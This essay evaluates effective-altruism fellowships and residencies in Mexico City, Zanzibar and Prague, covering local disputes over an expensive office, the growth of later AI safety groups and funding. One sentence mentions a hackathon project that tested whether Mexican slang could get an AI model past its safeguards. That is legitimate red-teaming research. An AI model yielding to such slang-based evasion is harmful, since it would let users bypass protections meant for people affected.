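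Local members considered the Haab building expensive even for Condesa. Malagón, by then the director of an organisation with Mexican staff, said that Haab's public prices would at least double her spending on office space. The organisers answered that Haab was cheaper in practice than many alternatives, because its staff handled catering, furniture and talks, and elsewhere they would have had to hire another person. The staff also prepared a weekly vegan menu, which the organisers had found difficult to get in the city. This is a convincing case for an eight-week programme with a full timetable, but a small charity that needs four desks and brings its own lunch would pay the higher rent without saving anything on catering. The commenter asked the organisers to publish their comparison with other offices, which would have shown how large the difference really was.

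**Discrimination.** The commenter said that public reviews of the building described classist treatment of Mexicans, and that few of its customers were Mexican. She had visited it when the local group was looking for an office, and people who had been there during the fellowship, some of them foreigners, had told her similar things unprompted. The organiser was surprised. She said she had heard of no incident and had found the staff, most of them Mexican, kind and welcoming. She asked anyone who knew of a case to report it. She also said that Malagón had never been to the office, and that fellows and visitors, several of them Latin American, had given her very positive feedback.

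The complaint is hard to judge from a distance because it rests on online reviews and second-hand reports. Feedback from the fellows could not have settled it either, because they had all chosen to come and had places in the programme, while the complaint was about local people who might walk in from the street or stay away.

The Condesa neighbourhood was at the centre of public anger over gentrification, as rich remote workers pushed up rents. One commenter wrote that local restaurants were translating their menus into English and using less chilli. The organiser acknowledged that the area was gentrified and international, but said this had some benefits for a global programme, since fellows from other poor countries who spoke no Spanish could get around comfortably. She added that the arrangement with the building let the team accept visitors from poor countries and pay for some of their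 places.

Both sides were thinking of people from poorer countries, but not the same people. A Kenyan or Indian researcher on a two-month visit might well find Condesa easier than the rest of the city, while a Mexican student who lives an hour away by bus and cannot afford the restaurant would find it harder. The local group had ruled out Condesa for its own workspace a year earlier because it was expensive and hard for residents to reach.

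The most serious complaint was about who got to decide. The commenter said local members had raised the same concerns during the 2022 fellowship, when planning their own workspace, and before a regional conference. They had the impression that projects from international groups took priority over local ones, and inferred that nobody thought Mexicans capable of leading. She criticised the organisers for posting only in English. Their form asked how people would like to use the office but gave them no place to say it was unsuitable. Another Mexican member, who had not seen the office, was more conciliatory. He thought the plan was sensible for the fellowship, but wanted the organisers to ask first what the Mexican community needed, because their choice could affect which local projects got started.

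The organisers could fairly reply that they were only asking what people wanted. They had also raised the money for a programme and run it, which gave them some right to choose their own building. But if the account of the earlier refusal is right, local people had already said what they wanted, and someone had turned them down. The organisers later closed the form, explaining that their plans were changing quickly, but did not say whether the objections had played any part. Neither proposal seems to have led to a permanent workspace.

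### What exists in Mexico now

Since then, most of the growth has been online and in other cities. Carreras con Impacto ("Careers with Impact") teaches Latin American students about global risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. It appears to be the organisation Malagón was directing during the dispute, since she described a Mexican staff, students from several countries and work with UNAM, the national university. In 2024 it reported 1,449 applications for its online courses. It accepted 351 people, and about two-thirds finished. It chose ten of 62 project proposals for 14 weeks of mentoring.

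Two students in the mentoring programme, Fernando Avalos and Jose Gelvez, co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Colombia. The organisation that ran the programme also asked its mentees what would have happened without it, and reported that 72.7% would not have carried out their projects, which would match eight people out of eleven. The group was small and was judging its own past, but the organisers of the 2022 fellowship did not ask their participants this question. Most applicants for the courses came from outside effective altruism, so they are unlikely to have been contacts from the fellowship.

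AI Safety México is active in Mérida, on the Yucatán peninsula, and in Guadalajara. Part of the group grew out of a weekly course that Silvia and Ángel Tenorio ran using material from BlueDot Impact, a provider of online AI safety courses. The participants later surveyed opinion in Yucatán and found wide support for government regulation and for a Mexican AI safety agency, as *AI Safety Mexico a pilot survey in Yucatan* describes. By 2026 the group was also meeting to discuss the *International AI Safety Report*. *About SALA AI*, an account of a Latin American AI conference, mentions these meetings. Its author belongs to both the group and EA Universidades México, a network for university students.

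AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* describes two sites the group ran in June 2026 for an international weekend of AI safety research organised by Apart Research. Of 106 people who registered, 65 took part, 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. They submitted 19 projects, including a test of whether Mexican slang could get past an AI model's safeguards. Four of the projects placed in the top half of entries worldwide, where an average group would have had nine or ten. The Mexican organisers were pleased with this because almost all the participants were beginners. One team won a place in a longer fellowship at Apart Research.

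The three days cost about $35 per person. Universities and a state innovation centre lent the rooms, and the organisers were volunteers. They worked mainly in Spanish and believed that this had removed a barrier. Malagón's critics in 2022 and the ITAM organisers' critics in 2024 had asked for something similar.

None of the organisers in Mérida or Guadalajara credited either Mexico City fellowship. They thanked Apart Research, the funder Schmidt Sciences and the many BlueDot members who gave their time. No participant had previously researched or published on AI safety. This is weak evidence against the fellowships, because the weekend was for beginners and far from the capital, but it suggests the fellowships' influence had not spread far.

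The clearest credit to the 2022 fellowship comes from Malagón. During the dispute, she said that it had shown her how people from underrepresented communities benefit from meeting the international community, and what it had done for their careers, but she didn't name anyone who had benefited. If the fellowship contributed to her own work at Carreras con Impacto, that would be an important result, but she was already organising courses and camps for Spanish speakers before the fellowship began.

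### Zanzibar

Zanzibar had no group before the 2023 residency, so any lasting group would have counted as growth. Neither the local group nor the pan-African one that Anne Nganga hoped for in her newsletter interview, *Update from the EA residency in Zanzibar* (2023), seems to have formed, or at least neither has left a public trace.

The residency's design made a local group unlikely. The residents had come from elsewhere, and Nganga, who is Kenyan, said in the same interview that they would go back to their home countries. Before the programme, an applicant had asked what would happen afterwards and whether fellows would get help to launch a start-up or fund their ideas. In the comments under the *Call for applications for Zanzibar residency*, Nganga replied by describing what fellows would get during the ten weeks and said she hoped they would form lasting networks. At least one interested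 reader was originally from Zanzibar, but it is not known whether he got a place, or how many residents had any reason to stay on the island. Daniel Yu and his staff were the most likely to remain, because they had a company to run.

Effective altruism in Africa has continued through other groups. Effective Altruism South Africa opened a series of online talks with one by Daniel Elabi about the community in Nigeria, a modest version of the pan-African exchange that Nganga wanted. Umoja Greenlands, an organisation that wrote an introduction to effective altruism for East Africans, has started a Facebook group for a regional community and invited others on the continent to get in touch. The 2026 Zanzalu residency returned to the island, but its listing on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* mentions no link with the earlier residency. It again brought people in for a fixed period,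 this time two weeks.

### Other reasons for growth

The three places differ most in what they had before the visitors came. Prague had paid staff, a meeting place and a history of running camps and workshops. Mexico City had two paid organisers for the Spanish-speaking world and a small local group. Zanzibar had neither staff nor members. Four years later, the Prague research group is well funded, Mexico has several active groups, mostly outside the capital, and Zanzibar has no visible community. One would predict this order from the starting points, without knowing about the residencies.

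Funding followed much the same order, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The people best placed to win a grant in 2025 were those who already had colleagues, an office and a legal body in 2022. The most direct case for money comes from Mexico City, where local members had just helped to host a three-month programme and were refused funding for their plan for what should come next. If someone had paid for their workspace, the outcome could have shown whether a residency can start a lasting community when that community has somewhere to continue. Epistea's house is not such a test, because it opened with the first season and its subsidy was running out within a year.

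Interest in AI safety has also risen in many places that did not host a hub. AI Safety Poland (2026) began with two people from the Polish effective altruism community and was reporting on its plans and results by early 2026. AI Safety Hungary had a director and three advisers by January 2026 and was hiring someone to run its operations. Neither country appears to have held a season. Within Mexico, the most visible AI safety groups are in Mérida and Guadalajara, not in Mexico City, which received about $720,000 for its two fellowships. Online courses, local volunteers and constant news coverage of the subject seem to have been enough to start a group.

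The seasons may still have contributed. Prague might have shrunk without one, for instance if its best people had left for Berkeley. Repeating the 2022 headcounts of full-time people in Prague and in Berlin, which had no season, would help to test this. If both counts have doubled, the season probably added little to the number of people in Prague. A much faster rise in Prague would be the first real sign that it had added more. The Berlin count was posted as a comment under the announcement, so a recount should not take much work.
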